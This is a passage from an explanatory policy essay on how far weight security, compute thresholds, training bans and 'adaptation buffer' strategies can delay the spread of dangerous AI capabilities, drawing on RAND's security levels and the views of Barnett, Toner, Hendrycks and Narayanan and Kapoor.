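An old model can also contribute to harm by helping to build a better one. How useful that help is depends on the thief's aim. If a state wants to lead in AI, an old model is less useful, because the developer it was stolen from does its research with a better one.

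A thief who wants a particular dangerous ability has an easier task, because the model needs to reach only a fixed level, even if the frontier has moved on. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy, but a thief with chips and good researchers might use it to help train a model that could. Sol would stop saving the thief time once a free model could do the same research work, but a successor trained before then would keep whatever Sol had contributed.

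## What can weight security and compute limits still achieve?

If other actors will reach a dangerous capability within months or years anyway, controls on AI can only delay it. Weight security makes models harder to steal. Limits on training compute either ban the largest training runs or put extra duties on whoever runs them. The value of both controls depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

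### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights divided attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and set out the measures a developer would need to stop each one. The measures for each group include those for all the weaker groups. RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the developer must do |
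|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Take basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Follow good industry practice everywhere; keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by state hackers | Isolate the stored weights; use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
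| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Store the weights on a network with no outside connection |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A level is therefore a rough guide to which attackers a developer can stop.

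One SL4 measure, a limit on how fast data can leave, can be useful even if it only slows a theft. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte. If the hardware let out only 5 gigabytes a day, copying that much would take 200 days, and by then a free model might be as good. But RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day sends out roughly 400 gigabytes of text, so a commercial model needs a much looser limit. A thief could also compress the weights to copy them faster. The models most worth stealing are unreleased ones, and a tight limit would work better for an unreleased model with only a few hundred users inside the company.

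### Where the developers stand

RAND assessed OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that relied on two unnamed people. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

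The dispute about the exact level matters little for theft by states. In its August risk report, Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who use previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections, and says no frontier developer can stop them. The exact level matters more for leaks, because SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee. At a company just below SL3, one person might be able to copy the weights and post them online.

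In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic claims to be highly protected against "most attackers". It plans to finish most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The improvements could therefore arrive some months after the first model that would be extremely valuable to a rival state.

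Isolated networks would help protect weights against states. In May, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to learn how much they would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less about the physical security such a network would need. A first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centres, also came out in 2026, but building a data centre that meets it would take much more work.

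Better security could slow the development of new models, as Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, says they would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks, partly to improve security, and its chief executive said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

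Suppose, for illustration, that strict security slows a developer by a tenth, or about five weeks of progress a year. A single theft could give a rival the developer's whole lead over free models, which is four to seven months on most tests. On those numbers, strict security is worth the delay if it prevents one theft every three to six years. Preventing even fewer thefts would be enough if the stolen models were unreleased and had a larger lead.

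### What protection is worth when a free equal is months away

RAND excluded openly released models from its report because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. Guarding a secret model is nearly as pointless once an openly released model has all of its dangerous capabilities.

According to Fortune (2026), some researchers believed in April that smaller, cheaper open models might already be capable of much of what Anthropic was withholding with Claude Mythos Preview. If they were right, guarding the weights achieved very little. Later tests suggest they were only partly right, since the best open model was still four to seven months behind in hacking in July. Finding a particular flaw is also easier than carrying out a whole attack.

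So for hacking, weight security probably gives defenders around half a year per model to prepare. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. A thief who took the weights in the first week would have eliminated most of that head start.

A developer's other safeguards also depend on weight security. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, which anyone can pay to use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation. The difference is that Fable 5 has more filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

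Gaining half a year can justify an expensive security programme because developers replace their models every few months. A programme that takes a year to build will mostly protect models that don't exist yet, and it has to keep protecting new ones as they are developed. Slowing down a single theft also does little against an attacker who stays inside the network and takes each new model.

Developers could guard old models less strictly once free models have caught up, and use the staff and equipment to protect new ones. They would first need to check each dangerous ability separately, because free models may still lack one that an old closed model has. Strict security would then still delay others from getting that ability by years.

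### Why a fixed compute limit covers less each year

Weight security doesn't stop people from training their own models. Governments have tried to track these developers by how much compute they use for training, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US order required developers to report the largest training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these rules rely on figures the developers report themselves.

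A compute threshold meant to pick out the world's most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ for a similar reason. But if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because the ability takes less compute each year.

The European threshold already misses some models that are more capable than ones it covers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is much more capable but took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

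Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because a run of that size could produce a model with some dangerous ability. If the catch-up rate is 10, developers can produce the same ability with 10²⁵ operations a year later, so the limit has to fall to 10²⁵ to keep covering it. In general, after t years the limit has to be

10²⁶ / rᵗ

where r is the catch-up rate. The limit would have to fall by about 9% a month if r is 3, 17% if it is 10 and 29% if it is 60. A government that reviewed the limit only once a year would have to set it a full year's progress too low each time, or let the ability through between reviews.

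The table shows the limit after each year. The figures in brackets are the number of H100 chips needed to reach it in three months, assuming they run at 40% of their rated speed.

| Catch-up rate | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10²⁶ (32,000) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ (11,000) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (3,600) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ (1,200) |
| 10 | 10²⁶ (32,000) | 10²⁵ (3,200) | 10²⁴ (320) | 10²³ (32) |
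| 60 | 10²⁶ (32,000) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ (540) | 2.8 × 10²² (9) | 4.6 × 10²⁰ (under 1) |

At first, an inspector has to find a cluster of 32,000 chips, which is hard to hide. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, after three years the inspector has to find just 32 chips, which fit in a cupboard. The limit would also be lower than the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so it would apply to many harmless projects at universities and small companies.

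Falling compute needs also undermine the technical methods for checking compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers splitting data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between the groups. Each group could still run models, but the groups could not easily combine for a large training run. But at a catch-up rate of 10, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would fit on 128 in about two years and five months.

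Meters built into the chips would take longer than that to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips have them. Over those five and a half to eight years, even a catch-up rate of 3 would cut the compute needed by a factor of 400 to 6,600. Scher and Thiergart still think countries could verify many agreements soon if they let inspectors into each other's data centres, since counting chips requires no new technology.

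Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) suggests that a threshold based on capability, rather than compute, may make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute. Regulators would not have to keep lowering such a threshold as compute requirements fall. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, so a capability threshold works better for deciding how to guard or release a model than for deciding whether a developer may train it.

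A fixed worldwide limit on compute would still delay dangerous abilities somewhat, because it would hold back the leaders too. For an ability that needs 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, a cap of 10²⁶ would mean a delay of two years if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, and about four years if it fell threefold. The real delay might be longer, because catch-up rates describe followers who can learn from a stronger model, and under a worldwide cap nobody would have one.

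### Not training dangerous models at all

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett argues that if governments want to contain catastrophically dangerous models, they will most likely have to prevent anyone from training them. His definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could greatly help to build such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either.

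Barnett's reason is that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters for people using it. They also couldn't rely on deleting it. Training normally leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves more along the way, so a developer could secretly keep one, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

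Barnett therefore describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a limit, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect each other. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, since better methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places and improve the monitoring technology so that they keep the option of stopping AI development, though he does not ask them to stop it now. He recommends starting early because no one can tell in advance when it will be too late.

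The restriction on research is the hardest part to defend. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, but concedes that verifying them could be difficult. He suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is conceivable because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. This approach stops working if AI does the research, and METR's finding that AI has probably already sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this will soon be a problem.

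Since August, it has also become less clear that the dangerous models are still in the future. Barnett assumed that governments could let people keep using existing models because those were not catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI has since given two of its models its highest risk rating for hacking. If either model meets Barnett's definition, his argument implies that governments need to monitor how people run it, as well as what developers train next. A supporter of the ban could reasonably answer that the next models may be far more dangerous and are still worth preventing.

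*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controls on which AI systems exist and who gets them also block beneficial uses, and become less feasible as more developers appear.

### Guarding the models or preparing for their spread

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a less drastic form of control. They accept that states will build powerful models, but want to keep those models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would track where advanced chips go, secure the weights of models that could do great harm, and build in safeguards against misuse. For rivalry between great powers, they propose a separate measure, the threat of sabotage against any state that tries to dominate AI.

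Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with them that advanced AI could help terrorists, that some would try to use it, and that one attack might kill thousands or millions of people. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying indefinitely to keep such abilities from spreading would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

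This is the best objection to the plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors. It applies most strongly to chips, for the reasons in the table above. Open releases weaken the rest of the plan, since a terrorist group can download a model instead of stealing one. The plan still has value because terrorist groups generally have much less money and skill than states, so even a barrier that fails after a few years could keep a dangerous ability from them for longer than from anyone else.

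Toner would rather use the delay than try to make it permanent. She calls the time before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. They might help power companies rework their security, build defensive software with the newest models, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Heim and Pilz similarly want leading developers to tell governments about dangerous abilities early, so that the time isn't wasted.

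The buffer can start before any model has the ability, if someone predicts it. If tests give six months' warning and freely available models gain the ability six months after the first closed one, defenders have a year to prepare. Toner therefore favours better forecasting as well as short delays before developers release powerful open models. In 2025, she thought forecasts of models that help novices make known pathogens were already clear enough that defenders should start preparing for them.

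The buffer may be too short, as Toner admits. She says she would not like the world's chances if AI advanced very quickly and several new threats arrived within a few years. Somebody could also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put even less trust in restricting access. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they argue for resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and recover from harm regardless of who has the models. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. They would put most defences in the systems that attacks target, such as email. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing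 or fraud, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but a given capability takes fewer of them each year.

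Resilience works best against frequent attacks that each do limited damage. An email filter is worth having even if it misses some fraud every day. But a single pandemic could kill millions before society recovers, and Heim and Pilz warn that biology may favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model. Resilience also takes time to build, so its supporters have some reason to want a delay, even if they don't think governments should try to enforce a long one.

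### How long the delay is and whether defences can be ready

These four positions depend partly on different guesses about how quickly advanced AI capabilities spread. Toner wrote that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip within only a couple of years. Epoch AI more recently put the delay at a year or less on several benchmarks. In hacking, open models are about half a year behind, so the delay is shorter than Toner seems to have had in mind.

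That is enough time to fix widely used software. In 2026 the PHP Foundation got its fixes to the largest hosting companies within months. Replacing old hospital equipment and persuading every small company to install updates will take longer. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned in August that organisations had limited time to prepare their defences. A hospital that spends half of that time waiting for money for new equipment won't be ready.

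Biological defences usually take longer. Even the covid-19 vaccines took most of a year, and stronger monitoring for new diseases would take several years. So the case for preparing during a short buffer, though good for hacking, is weak for biology. Governments need either to start preparing well before a model has the ability, or to have a much longer delay than weight security can provide as long as developers keep releasing open models.

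### Whether anyone can restrain open releases and research

Stopping open releases would cause a longer delay than any improvement in weight security. Without open releases, most actors with small budgets would have to wait years until they could afford a model of their own, instead of waiting about half a year for a free one.

The US government could impose such a rule on American developers, but most of the best open models come from China. A ban in one country would leave the other country's models available to everyone, so an effective ban would need an agreement between the two governments. China's government might agree to withhold a model that could help terrorists make a virus, since a pandemic would reach China too. It has less reason to withhold models that mainly help Chinese companies compete. A rule limited to particular abilities therefore seems more achievable than a general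 one, and would do less harm to ordinary users.

Toner would accept such delays, and says that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want little more than an extra year or two before open release. Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about restricting open models. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that locking down dangerous weights has little effect unless open developers do it as well. Barnett's regime requires the most restraint, because it has to cover training and research too.

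Research is harder to restrict than the release of weights. A law can forbid developers from deliberately publishing weights, but methods can also get out without anyone deciding to publish them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them, some of which take only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting research compute would be a crude alternative, given Barnett's earlier finding that a strict cap would have ruled out only about half of the past improvements he studied.

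Stopping the research itself would also mean asking the leading developers to give up the improvements that keep them ahead.
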